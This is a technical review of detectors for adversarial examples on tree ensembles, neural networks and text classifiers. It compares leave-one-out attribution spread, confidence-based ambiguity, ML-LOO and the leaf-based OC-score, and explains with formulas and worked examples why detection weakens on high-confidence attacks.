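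For GROOT, some of the limits hardly restrict the attacker, because every feature runs from 0 to 1 and a limit of 1 allows any value. Twice GROOT's median reaches 1 on covtype, and five times the median exceeds 1 on ijcnn1 and the digits as well. The attacker could then replace the input with a real example of the other class. The model would classify it correctly, so there would be no adversarial example to detect.

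Devos and colleagues noticed that Veritas often returned the same example for GROOT at both larger limits. They attribute this to the small number of adversarial examples available. On the digits, the limits are probably also a reason, because 0.8 and 2 both barely constrain the attacker. Where the two sets contain the same examples, a steady AUC between them doesn't show whether the score still works on more distant attacks.

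A limit based on the median also lets some inputs be pushed much farther past the boundary than others. Suppose the median is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02. An input that flips after a change of 0.002 can be pushed ten times as far as necessary, while one that needs 0.018 can barely cross the boundary. Attacks at twice the median therefore probably include some that the model still classifies with low confidence.

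### Sorting the attacks by confidence

In a 2023 study, Devos and colleagues compared two low-confidence attacks (LT-attack and Kantchelian) with two high-confidence ones (Veritas and Cube). The table gives the average AUCs, with standard deviations for the leave-one-out score.

| Model | Leave-one-out, low confidence | Leave-one-out, high confidence | Ambiguity, low confidence | Ambiguity, high confidence |
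|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.80 ± 0.19 | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.54 ± 0.18 | 0.45 ± 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| GROOT | 0.52 ± 0.26 | 0.43 ± 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The leave-one-out score falls for all three models, but only XGBoost starts from a useful level. The large standard deviations mostly reflect differences between datasets, since retraining on different folds barely changed the overall AUCs. We can't tell from them whether the declines of 0.09 for the two forests are reliable. Because the same datasets contribute to both columns, we would need to know how many of them declined, which the averages don't show.

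The groups in this table differ in confidence, distance and method, so the table does not repeat the distance experiment. The low-confidence methods also minimise distance, so distance and confidence rise together. Devos and colleagues also suspect that some of Cube's examples are closer to ordinary outliers than to deceptive inputs.

"High confidence" is also relative. On XGBoost's high-confidence attacks, ambiguity has an average AUC of 0.63 across the datasets, so the model was still less sure of a random attack than of a random normal input 63% of the time. Yet the leave-one-out score was already close to guessing on these attacks.

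The forests' results on low-confidence attacks are harder to explain. Ambiguity detected these attacks almost perfectly, so nearly all of them lay close to the boundary, where the attributions should be widely spread. Yet the leave-one-out score was little better than guessing, so being near the boundary is evidently not enough to make it work.

Two individual datasets make the same point:

- On webspam, where the leave-one-out score worked well on XGBoost but not on the random forest, ambiguity had an AUC of 0.96 for both. Confidence separated attacks from normal pages equally well on both models, so it can't account for the difference.
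- On ijcnn1, GROOT's reversed ranking held for all four attack methods, including the two that stop near the boundary. Ambiguity had an AUC of 0.99 on the same attacks, so the model was not unusually confident about them.

Devos and colleagues also sorted XGBoost's test inputs by confidence, regardless of which attack had produced them, and measured each detector's accuracy in a window that moved from the least to the most confident. This better separates the effect of confidence from the choice of attack. They showed results for four datasets, and the leave-one-out score did badly at every confidence level on all of them except the digits. So on electricity, covtype and ijcnn1, the score had little signal to lose as confidence rose, although the analysis used one cut-off throughout and might have missed a weak ranking.

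### Why ML-LOO shows the opposite order

Yang and colleagues expected the output score to fail on confident attacks. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports the related finding that a network's gradients can become vanishingly small far from the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues intended ML-LOO's middle layers to solve the output score's failure, and tested them on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with attacks of varying confidence.

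For the Carlini–Wagner attack, they varied $c$, the minimum logit lead that the wrong class must reach. The training attacks used odd values from 1 to 29, chosen so that the network was about as confident on attacks as on natural images. For PGD, they varied the largest change allowed to any pixel, from 1/255 to 8/255 in training. They trained one detector on each mixture of attacks and tested it on three groups.

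| Attack tested | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, low confidence ($c=0$) | 0.711 | 12% | 34% |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed | 0.840 | 25% | 59% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence ($c=50$) | 0.988 | 87% | 97% |
| PGD, low confidence (limit 0.005) | 0.767 | 9% | 33% |
| PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 60% | 84% |
| PGD, high confidence (limit 0.03) | 0.996 | 89% | 99% |

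Low-confidence attacks, which should be the easiest to detect with the simple score, are the hardest to detect here. They still leave a trace in the network. In the main experiment, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.995 against Carlini–Wagner attacks, and those appear to be the same low-confidence test images, since the rival detector KD+BU has an AUC of 0.623 on both sets and the same catch rates at all three false-alarm settings. The big difference between the experiments is in the training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector trained on $c=0$ attacks catches 86% of them, while one trained on the mixture catches 12%.

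A likely explanation is that logistic regression learns whichever signs help it detect its training attacks. A wide spread at the output is a useful sign of an attack when the training attacks stop at the boundary, but a poor one when the model classifies them as confidently as natural images. The regression then has to rely on other neurons, and it may even learn to treat a wide output spread as normal.

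In an invented example with one output and one middle neuron, a detector trained on attacks near the boundary uses only the output spread. Another detector, trained on confident attacks, subtracts the output spread from the middle spread.

| Input | Output spread | Middle spread | Output only | Middle minus output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Low-confidence attack | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
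| High-confidence attack | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Each detector ranks its own kind of attack highest and the other kind below the normal input. Adding the two spreads would catch both kinds, since the total is 0.13 for the normal input and 0.40 and 0.41 for the two attacks. A detector trained on both kinds could in principle learn to add them. The Carlini–Wagner mixture contained no attacks with $c=0$, and in the two-class case only attacks with $c=1$ or $c=3$ would stop at a confidence below about 95%.

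This can't fully explain the PGD results, because the PGD mixture included very small limits. Perhaps there were too few of them to influence the weights much, or perhaps weak PGD attacks are hard to detect even with training. Yang and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities by training a detector on weak PGD attacks alone, but they did not.

In the transfer test described earlier, which ran in the opposite direction, ML-LOO trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks near the boundary and did much worse on FGSM. In both experiments it lost accuracy when the test attacks differed in strength from the training attacks. So its good results on confident attacks don't contradict the poor results on trees, where the simple score uses no middle layers and isn't trained.

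All three other detectors trained or tested on the same mixtures also did better on high-confidence attacks than on low-confidence ones, so this pattern is not specific to attributions. ML-LOO had the highest AUC in all six tests, but it missed three quarters of the mixed Carlini–Wagner attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Confident attacks on text

Text attacks usually stop as soon as the label changes. Yin and colleagues made them continue until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on SNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences are logically related. They call the results far-boundary examples.

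The attacks gained this extra confidence with little loss of meaning or success rate. In one news item, replacing "rock" with "trembles" changed the label, and the classifier gave the new label a probability of 57%. Replacing "still" with "again" as well raised that to 95%. People rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and film-review extracts from SST-2 averaged 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 barely changed, from 95.1% to 94.8%. "Far" refers to the distance past the decision boundary, and a far-boundary text may still look much like the original.

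These examples weakened two existing detectors, but both still did better than random guessing, contrary to what Yin and colleagues report. They compare the detectors' F1 scores with 50, but they also set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms. At that threshold, a random detector would catch 10% of attacks and have an F1 score of about 17. The two detectors' F1 scores were all higher than that, and their AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93.

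The loss was still serious. The table gives the share of TextFooler attacks on BERT that each method caught at a 10% false alarm rate, first for ordinary attacks and then for far-boundary ones. RDE, one of the two existing detectors, measures how typical a text's internal representation is of its predicted class. Word masking repeatedly hides random words and records the average drop in the predicted class's probability. Dropout switches off random neurons instead and measures how much the probabilities vary.

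| Texts | RDE | Word masking | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63% → 32% | 61% → 55% | 52% → 54% |
| AG News | 96% → 72% | 99% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Yelp | 72% → 32% | 76% → 70% | 72% → 71% |
| SNLI | 46% → 43% | 60% → 32% | 65% → 60% |

Word masking is the closest of these methods to leave-one-out attribution, and it lost only a few points on three datasets. That is mildly encouraging for WDR, the word-removal detector discussed in the previous section. But word masking hides 10% to 40% of the words at once on those datasets, so it can remove several planted words together. WDR removes one word at a time, and the remaining planted words may be enough to keep the classifier confident.

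On SNLI, word masking's catch rate fell by almost half. SNLI texts average only eight words, so this may be another sign of how hard short texts are. Dropout held up much better. ADDMU, Yin and colleagues' own detector, combines dropout with word masking, but on SNLI it caught 54% of the far-boundary attacks, fewer than dropout alone.

Some missed attacks may not have been adversarial. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel ordinary attacked reviews. For BAE attacks on SST-2, people thought the attack had changed the sentiment in 60% of the examples that ADDMU missed, but in only 14% of those it caught. One attack had turned "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen". As with GROOT's largest limits, an attack on text may change the input so much that the new label is right.

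### Distance without confidence, and confidence without distance

Image experiments show that an input can be very far from the original without producing an unusual output. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes changes that grow until a picture looks like pure noise, while the network keeps its original label with a confidence of about 1.0. These aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, since the label never changes. The network's internal features didn't always look unusual either. One detector that compared them with those of training images flagged none of the standard examples.

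Kalita and Singh (2026) report the reverse case in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They attacked images with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by at most 2/255, less than 1% of its range. Using low confidence as a warning sign gave an AUC of 0.37, so the networks tended to be more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. Kalita and Singh then applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation, blur or added noise. Measuring how stable the prediction and its confidence were under these changes gave an AUC of 0.83.

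A confidently misclassified image can therefore still be unstable. But Kalita and Singh found this instability using rotation and blur, which change most of the image at once. Leave-one-out attribution might well not detect it, because it changes only one pixel value at a time.

Some recent detectors still rely on attacks staying near the boundary. One of them, A²D, attacks each incoming image again and flags it if a small further change flips the prediction. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) treats A²D as the strongest existing detector without a formal guarantee in its comparison on ImageNet. Continuing the original attack well past the boundary would make the second attack harder, so A²D would probably lose accuracy in the same circumstances as the leave-one-out score.

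### Combining signals that move in opposite directions

If one signal weakens with distance and another strengthens, a detector could use both. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) combined two such signals in a detector for image classifiers. Recovery testing uses small models trained on normal images to reconstruct the network's middle layers from its last layer, and looks for large errors. Logit-layer testing slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the middle layers.

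Four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet were tested at sizes from 0.01 to 0.1 of the pixel range. As the attacks grew, recovery testing generally improved, while logit-layer testing often got worse. The combined score varied more smoothly than either. The detectors were trained for a shorter time than in the main experiments, and the results are shown as curves, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values.

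Logit-layer testing also weights its result by the entropy of the network's output, which is highest when probability is spread evenly across the classes. Without this weighting, the test's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.594 against PGD but hardly changed against FGSM. This dependence on entropy may help explain why the logit-layer test performs worse on larger attacks, though Yun and colleagues did not test that separately.

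How they combine the parts could matter as much as which parts they chose. They convert each score to a scale on which normal images average 0, then square the two values and add them. A score of −3 counts as much as a score of 3, so the detector flags both unusually low and unusually high values. On trees, this step would at least have stopped GROOT's reversed scores on ijcnn1 from making attacks look safer than normal inputs.

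## Why does the signal fade, and why does it sometimes reverse?

The leave-one-out score probably fades because the function that turns a model's raw score into a probability is nearly flat at high confidence. It can reverse when an attack moves an important feature towards the reference value, because replacing that feature then changes little. Neither explanation is a published finding. Yang and colleagues offer only their conjecture about unstable regions, and Devos and colleagues report the failures on trees without deriving them from the leave-one-out formula. But both explanations follow from that formula, and the published AUCs offer some tests of them.

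### Confidence flattens the output

XGBoost adds up its leaf values to get a raw score $z$ and returns the probability $p = \sigma(z)$. Suppose that setting feature $k$ to the reference value lowers $z$ by $a_k$. The slope of the sigmoid at $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so for a small $a_k$

$$\phi_k = \sigma(z) - \sigma(z - a_k) \approx p(1-p)\,a_k$$

and the leave-one-out score is roughly

$$\text{score}(x) \approx p(1-p)\cdot \mathrm{std}_k\{a_k\}$$

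The slope is with respect to $z$, not the features, so it doesn't matter that the trees are step functions. The same factor appears in neural networks with many classes, where $a_k$ is the drop in the predicted class's logit minus a weighted average of the drops in the other classes' logits.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the decision boundary and approaches 0 as the model becomes certain. For an input with ambiguity $A$, it equals $\frac{A}{2}\left(1-\frac{A}{2}\right)$. The mean ambiguities that Devos and colleagues report for the phoneme dataset give these values:

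| Inputs | Mean ambiguity | $p(1-p)$ | Relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.017 | 0.0084 | 1 |
| Closest attacks | 0.68 | 0.224 | 27 |
| Attacks at five times the median | 0.008 | 0.0040 | 0.47 |

If the shifts $a_k$ were equally spread in all three groups, the closest attacks would score about 27 times as high as normal inputs, and the distant ones about half as high. The detector would go from nearly perfect to worse than guessing without any change in how the model uses its features.

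These figures are rough. A mean ambiguity of 0.017 could come from a model whose predictions are all fairly confident, or from one whose predictions are certain for most inputs and completely uncertain for a few. Devos and colleagues also don't specify which kind of ensemble produced the means. XGBoost seems likely, because their random forests were only 86% accurate on phoneme and are unlikely to have averaged 99% confidence.

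The approximation becomes inaccurate when a single feature has a large effect, so the next table uses the exact sigmoid, starting from the probabilities that correspond to the three mean ambiguities. Each cell shows how far the probability falls when removing a feature lowers $z$ by the given amount.

| Drop in $z$ | Normal, $p = 0.9915$ | Closest, $p = 0.66$ | Distant, $p = 0.996$ |
|---|---|---|---|
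| 1 | 0.014 | 0.243 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.572 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.767 | 0.655 | 0.614 |

For a drop of 1, the closest attack loses 17 times as much probability as the normal input. For a drop of 3, it loses about four times as much, and for any drop above roughly 5.4, it loses less. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so a confident prediction can lose more probability when removing a feature overturns it. Saturation therefore keeps the scores of normal inputs low only if removing a single feature can't flip their predictions.

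### A check against the published AUCs

If the shifts were equally spread for every input, the leave-one-out score and ambiguity would rank inputs identically. In practice the spread varies between inputs, which adds noise. On XGBoost's low-confidence attacks, the leave-one-out score had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for ambiguity.

The two scores should still tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets, at least for models that use a sigmoid. Across the eight datasets in the 2023 results from Devos and colleagues, the correlation between the two scores' AUCs is 0.84 for XGBoost, or 0.74 without webspam, the dataset where both scores do best. The correlation is 0.04 for random forests and −0.25 for GROOT.

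Eight datasets are too few for precise correlations, but the difference between boosted trees and forests matches the formula's prediction. A random forest averages its trees' probabilities and applies no sigmoid. If removing a feature changes the votes of 20 trees out of 100, the probability changes by 0.2, no matter how confident the forest was. The attributions of confident normal inputs therefore don't shrink, so an attack near the boundary doesn't stand out.

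This would explain why the leave-one-out score did so badly on the forests' low-confidence attacks. The score is higher near the boundary only if something lowers it elsewhere, as the sigmoid does in boosted trees.

Removing the sigmoid would therefore be a poor remedy. Measuring the spread of the shifts in $z$ directly would stop high confidence from hiding an attack, but it would also remove the factor that makes the closest attacks stand out, and XGBoost's AUCs might fall as low as the forests'.

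### Why Integrated Gradients does worse

The same reasoning may explain why some attribution methods reveal attacks better than others. With two classes, the plain gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$, so it also shrinks on normal images that the model classifies confidently. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a reference input to the image, and this path can cross regions where the model's output changes steeply even if the output is flat around the image.

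According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the reference input. Suppose the reference is a black image, for which the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.10. The attributions then total 0.89 for a natural image with a probability of 0.99, but only 0.50 for an attacked image with a probability of 0.60. Either image could still have the larger spread, because positive and negative attributions cancel in the total, but high confidence no longer guarantees small attributions.

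*SoK* (2022), a study of explanation methods in security, fits this account. It found that the spread of attributions could reveal attacks, but with Integrated Gradients the spread did not differ statistically significantly between normal and attacked images. The approach also missed attacks of mixed confidence, as expected from saturation. Even with a suitable attribution method, each dataset needed its own spread measure and threshold.

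### How an attack can narrow the spread

Saturation can bring a distant attack's score below a normal input's, but it can't explain reversals on forests, which have no sigmoid. A small invented forest shows another way a reversal can happen. It has ten trees, each with a single split. Six trees test feature A, two test B and two test C. A tree votes for the positive class if its feature exceeds 0.5, and the probability of that class is the share of trees that vote for it.

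An input with A = 0.52 and B = C = 0.9 gets positive votes from all ten trees, so the probability is 1. Setting A to 0 removes six votes, and setting either B or C to 0 removes two. The attributions for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.189.

An attacker now lowers A to 0.49. Six trees change their votes, the probability falls to 0.4, and the label flips. Setting A to 0 has no further effect, because the attack has already moved it below the only threshold. The attributions are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, and their standard deviation is 0.094, half of what it was.

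The ambiguity of the same input rises from 0 to 0.8. So an attack can end up close to the boundary, where ambiguity detects it easily, and still have a narrower spread than the original. This matches the results for GROOT on the ijcnn1 dataset, where ambiguity had an AUC of 0.99 and the leave-one-out score had one of 0.04.

The standard deviation also doesn't show whether the attributions are positive or negative, which would help here. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) argues that an attribution's sign should show whether raising a feature pushes the input towards the target class. In its example, a test for Alzheimer's disease, a larger hippocampus points to a healthy brain. In the ten-tree forest, the attack changes the attributions for the predicted class from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0, −0.2 and −0.2, so no feature supports the new label when compared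 with its reference value.

In this forest, the spread exposes attacks that raise A but not attacks that lower it. For a negative input with A = 0.48 and B = C = 0.1, no tree votes positive and setting any feature to 0 changes nothing, so the spread is 0. If an attacker raises A to 0.51, the label becomes positive and A's attribution becomes 0.6. The spread rises to 0.283, higher than that of any of the other three inputs.

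### Does concentrated evidence explain the low AUCs?

The forest in this example depends heavily on one feature, and attacks on real ensembles also tend to use few features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets, webspam and handwritten digits. In both, more than 90% of the features each changed in at most 5% of the attacks. Across ten datasets, they could restrict the search to an average of 17% of the features and still find an adversarial example about 90% of the time when one existed.

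Concentrated evidence may therefore cause some reversals, but several results don't fit it as a general explanation:

- **Webspam and digits.** Attacks concentrate on few features in both datasets, yet the leave-one-out score's AUC on random forests was 0.36 for webspam and 0.93 for digits. The digit tasks were not identical, since Cascioli and colleagues separated 0–4 from 5–9 and the detection study separated 2s from 4s.
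- **Boosted trees.** If the ten trees formed a boosted ensemble, each returning 1 or −1, the attack would cut the spread from 0.414 to 0.055. That is a much stronger reversal than in the forest, but the score works better on XGBoost than on forests.
- **Random forests.** Cascioli and colleagues found that attacks on random forests generally required slightly more features than attacks on XGBoost or GROOT. The random forests' worse results therefore don't seem to come from unusually concentrated attacks.

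These tests are indirect because attackers do not always change the features that a normal prediction depends on. A feature could be decisive but too far from its threshold for a small attack to push it across.

Perturbation size should also matter. Real ensembles test a feature at many thresholds, and an attack reduces the feature's attribution to zero only if it moves the feature below the lowest one. Larger changes can do this to more features. On random forests, the score's AUC tends to fall as the closest attacks get larger. It was 0.93 on the digits (median change 0.0098), 0.58 on higgs (0.012), and 0.39 on covtype (0.08). Webspam is again an exception, with the smallest median change (0.0041) and the lowest AUC. The median changes come from the 2022 version of the study, whose settings differed somewhat.

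One possible reason is that 0.0041 is not a small change for webspam. If most pages have values very close to a feature's minimum, a tiny step on the rescaled range could move a page's value below all of that feature's thresholds. Devos and colleagues do not report how the values are distributed, so this is only a guess.

Class balance could make a reversal more extreme. In the ten-tree forest, suppose a share $q$ of the inputs are originally positive, both among normal inputs and among those the attacker chooses. A lowered-A attack outscores only the negative normal inputs, while a raised-A attack outscores everything, so

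$$\text{AUC} = q(1-q) + (1-q) = 1 - q^2$$

The AUC is 0.75 with balanced classes and 0.19 with $q = 0.9$, the share of the larger class in ijcnn1. So the overall ranking can reverse if most attacks start from the class whose evidence lies in high feature values, even though attacks on the other class are easy to detect.

This formula doesn't reach the measured 0.04, and it fails on other datasets. Both kinds of forest have AUCs between 0.34 and 0.39 on calhouse and covtype, even though the classes there are almost exactly balanced. Attacks on both classes must often narrow the spread in these datasets, which is possible if each class has some evidence in high feature values. On ijcnn1, the random forest also has a much milder reversal than GROOT, with an AUC of 0.37, although the class balance is the same.

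### Changing the reference value

In the example, lowering A hides the attack because the reference value is 0. The result changes with a reference value of 0.7, which might be a feature's average. The last column averages each feature's attributions over both reference values before measuring the spread.

| Input | Reference 0 | Reference 0.7 | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, original | 0.189 | 0 | 0.094 |
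| Positive, attacked | 0.094 | 0.283 | 0.189 |
| Negative, original | 0 | 0.189 | 0.094 |
| Negative, attacked | 0.283 | 0.094 | 0.189 |

Moving the reference value to the other side of the threshold shifts the reversal to the other class. Averaging over the two reference values removes the reversal, and every attacked input then has twice the spread of its original. The result would be less tidy in a real ensemble, because this example is symmetric, but it suggests that relying on a single reference value is part of the problem.

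Averaging over reference values is already established in research on explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version by Erion and colleagues that replaces the fixed reference with an average over the training data. It also warns that the mean input, though a more natural choice than 0, may be highly atypical. For the leave-one-out score, averaging would multiply the number of model runs by the number of reference values, which is practical on trees but less so on images.

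The basic difficulty is that a model can't ignore a feature, so a "missing" feature has to be given a value it could really have. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out the resulting ambiguity and calls the usual choice of 0 reasonable but arbitrary. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) explains that a black reference exaggerates the importance of white pixels and understates that of black ones, even if the black pixels make up the object.

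### Black pixels

Whether black is a neutral reference depends on the image collection. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) contrasts MNIST, where the background is black, with collections such as ImageNet, which have no neutral colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of black pixels on a car, which may matter a great deal to the prediction even though a black reference hides their effect.

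Setting a black pixel to black doesn't change the input, so the pixel's attribution is exactly 0, both for the model's output and for every neuron in the middle layers. On a mostly black image, the interquartile range of the attributions can therefore be exactly 0 until an attack adds faint noise to the background. A threshold just above 0 could catch such an attack, however small the attributions were.

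This could have contributed to ML-LOO's AUC of 1.000 on MNIST, especially against attacks that alter most of the image. It doesn't easily explain the equally good result against JSMA, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible. If 150 of a digit image's 784 pixels are not black and an attack brightens 20 more, at most 22% of the attributions can differ from 0, so the interquartile range is still 0.

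The tree studies use the standard deviation, which is not exactly 0 for such images, but the direction of the attack could still matter. Most pixels in a digit image are already at the reference value, and an attack can only raise them. In the ten-tree example, moving a feature away from its reference value exposes the attack. Pullovers and coats fill more of the frame than digits do, so attacks on clothing images can darken more pixels, which may hide the attacks.

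The results are consistent with this. All three kinds of ensemble have a higher AUC on the digits than on the clothing, and ordinary classification errors do not fully explain the gap. But digits and clothing differ in other ways, and Devos and colleagues did not record how often their attacks brightened or darkened pixels.

### Inputs that could not exist

Tabular data has no equivalent of an image's empty background. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) notes that 0 may reasonably represent missing information in a pixel but not in other kinds of features, and recommends choosing a reference value that suits the data's distribution. In the tree experiments, 0 is just each feature's minimum.

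Replacing one value while leaving the others alone can also produce an impossible input. California's coast runs south-east, so changing only the latitude of a house on the far northern coast to the state's southernmost value puts it in the Pacific Ocean. A tree ensemble still returns a prediction for that location, but it had no training examples from there to learn from.

Similar problems occur with images. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* reports that filling part of a photograph with values drawn from a Gaussian distribution produced images clearly unlike the training data, and that the resulting attributions did not distinguish the important areas. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, as a more sensible way to represent a missing region.

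The problem is probably worse for tables with few features than for images. Setting one colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph to 0 alters one feature in 3,072 and leaves the picture almost unchanged, whereas setting one feature to 0 in calhouse alters an eighth of the input. With so few features, the attributions partly measure how the ensemble behaves on strange combinations of values, for both normal and attacked inputs. This would add noise to the score and push its AUC towards 0.5, but it would not explain why so many AUCs are below 0.5.

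### What the middle layers may keep

ML-LOO can avoid saturation because it also measures the spread of attributions at neurons before the softmax function, where the factor $p(1-p)$ does not appear. The high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attacks, with $c = 50$, give the wrong class a logit lead of at least 50. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a lead of more than about 17 rounds the probability to exactly 1, so every attribution at the output is exactly 0 unless removing a single pixel value cuts the lead by more than 30.

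Yang and colleagues expect uncertainty in the middle layers, and a small invented network shows one form it could take. One middle neuron responds to cats and another to dogs, and each outputs 0 unless its total input is positive. The raw score for "cat" is the cat neuron's activation minus the dog neuron's.

| Image | Cat neuron | Dog neuron | Raw score for "cat" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
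| Normal cat | 8 | 0 | 8 | 99.97% |
| Normal dog | 0 | 8 | −8 | 99.97% |
| Cat altered to be classified as a dog | 6 | 14 | −8 | 99.97% |

The model is equally confident on all three images, with $p(1-p)$ about 0.0003 for each, so you can't tell from the output that the third is unusual. But an inactive neuron stays at 0 when a single pixel changes slightly, so its attributions have no spread. Only one neuron has attributions that vary in each normal image, while both do in the attacked image. A logistic regression can add the two spreads, which gives the attacked image a higher total.

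The example depends on the attack leaving some of the original evidence in place. A stronger attack could also switch off the cat neuron, and this layer's activations would then resemble those of a normal dog image. An earlier layer might still retain a trace of the cat, since the attacked picture looks like one, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

ML-LOO's AUC of 0.988 on the attacks with $c = 50$ is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The regression could also have learned to treat an extremely narrow spread at the output as a sign of an attack, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much each layer contributed.

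Yang and colleagues provide better evidence by testing an attacker who knew about the detector. Their attack changed the label while keeping the standard deviation of the output attributions below the alarm threshold. It always evaded a detector that used only the output. They report that it did not completely evade the multi-layer detector, though they don't say how many images that detector caught. The middle layers must therefore have contained some sign of the attack that the spread of the output attributions no longer showed.

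The leaves an input reaches in a tree ensemble also carry information that the final output loses. Devos and colleagues altered 100 correctly classified test inputs in each of five folds, once with an attack and once at random. The random changes matched the attack's maximum size and number of altered features. Overall, the attacks sent inputs to different leaves in many more trees than the random changes did, though the difference was weaker on the phoneme dataset, which has five features.

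This internal effect grew with perturbation size, and it grew more for attacks than for random changes. While the spread of the output attributions on XGBoost faded with distance, the set of leaves that an input reached became more unusual. A detector that examined the leaves could therefore use a signal that gets stronger as the leave-one-out score gets weaker.

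## How does it compare with other detectors, and can it be relied on?

On tree ensembles, the leave-one-out score does worse than ambiguity, which uses only the model's confidence, and much worse than the OC-score, which is based on which tree leaves an input reaches. All three detectors are likely to do worse in practice than in experiments, because real attacks may be rare and attackers may know the test.

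### Counting unusual leaves

The "OC" in the name of Devos and colleagues' detector stands for "output configuration", the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree. Even a small ensemble has far more possible lists than training examples. On the Californian housing data, an XGBoost model with eight trees has 385,214 possible lists, while the dataset has 20,600 examples. An attack that moves a few features across their thresholds changes the leaves reached in some trees but not others, and the resulting combination may be unlike any in the training data.

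The detector stores the leaf lists of the training examples that the model classifies correctly. It compares a new input only with the stored examples of the class that the model predicts for it. For each of these examples, it counts the trees in which the example and the new input reach different leaves. The smallest count is the OC-score. Here is an invented case with five trees and two stored examples, A and B. The numbers in the second column are just labels for the leaves.

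| | Leaves reached | Differences from A | Differences from B | OC-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 | | | |
| Example B | 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 | | | |
| Normal input | 3, 1, 4, 2, 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Attacked input | 7, 1, 2, 2, 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Devos and colleagues prove that adversarial examples have a higher expected OC-score than normal inputs, but the proof assumes that attacks produce unusual leaf lists. The experiments matter more than the proof because this assumption is the main thing in doubt.

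The table compares the OC-score with ambiguity, the leave-one-out score and two general anomaly detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. The local outlier factor flags inputs that have fewer training examples close by than their neighbours do. Each cell gives the average AUC for low-confidence attacks, then for high-confidence ones.

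| Detector | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.70 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.77 |

The OC-score is the only detector that works well both on attacks that leave the model unsure and on those that leave it confident. Ambiguity is slightly better than the OC-score when the model is unsure, but much worse when it is confident. The anomaly detectors do better on high-confidence attacks than on low-confidence ones, probably because high-confidence attacks move inputs farther from the training data. On GROOT, where attacks need the largest changes, the local outlier factor almost matches the OC-score.

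### Does leave-one-out add anything to confidence?

Ambiguity needs no extra runs because it uses the probability the model already computes for its prediction. The leave-one-out score needs one extra run per feature, so there should be evidence that it detects adversarial examples that ambiguity misses.

On tree models, ambiguity had a higher AUC than the leave-one-out score in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was XGBoost on the handwritten digits, where the leave-one-out score had an AUC of 0.89 and ambiguity 0.88, a difference well within the variation between folds. Ambiguity's average AUC was 0.81 on XGBoost, 0.88 on random forests and 0.84 on GROOT, compared with 0.69, 0.50 and 0.48 for the leave-one-out score. Ambiguity also had the higher average on high-confidence attacks, where a method that uses more than confidence should have an advantage.

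Because the leave-one-out score on XGBoost depends partly on confidence, much of its success there may come from information that ambiguity already provides. It performs worse than ambiguity, but combining the two could still help. Devos and colleagues tested each score separately, so their results don't show whether it does.

The evidence on neural networks has a similar gap. The ML-LOO paper compares its method with three detectors that use hidden layers, but not with one that just flags low-confidence predictions. ML-LOO must detect more than low confidence, because it catches most attacks on which the network is very confident. But for attacks that stop at the decision boundary, we don't know how much it improves on that simpler detector.

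### Tests by other researchers

The OC-score's developers ran the comparison on trees, using default settings for both anomaly detectors and a single reference value for the leave-one-out score. Tuning might have improved these competing methods, so an independent test would be valuable.

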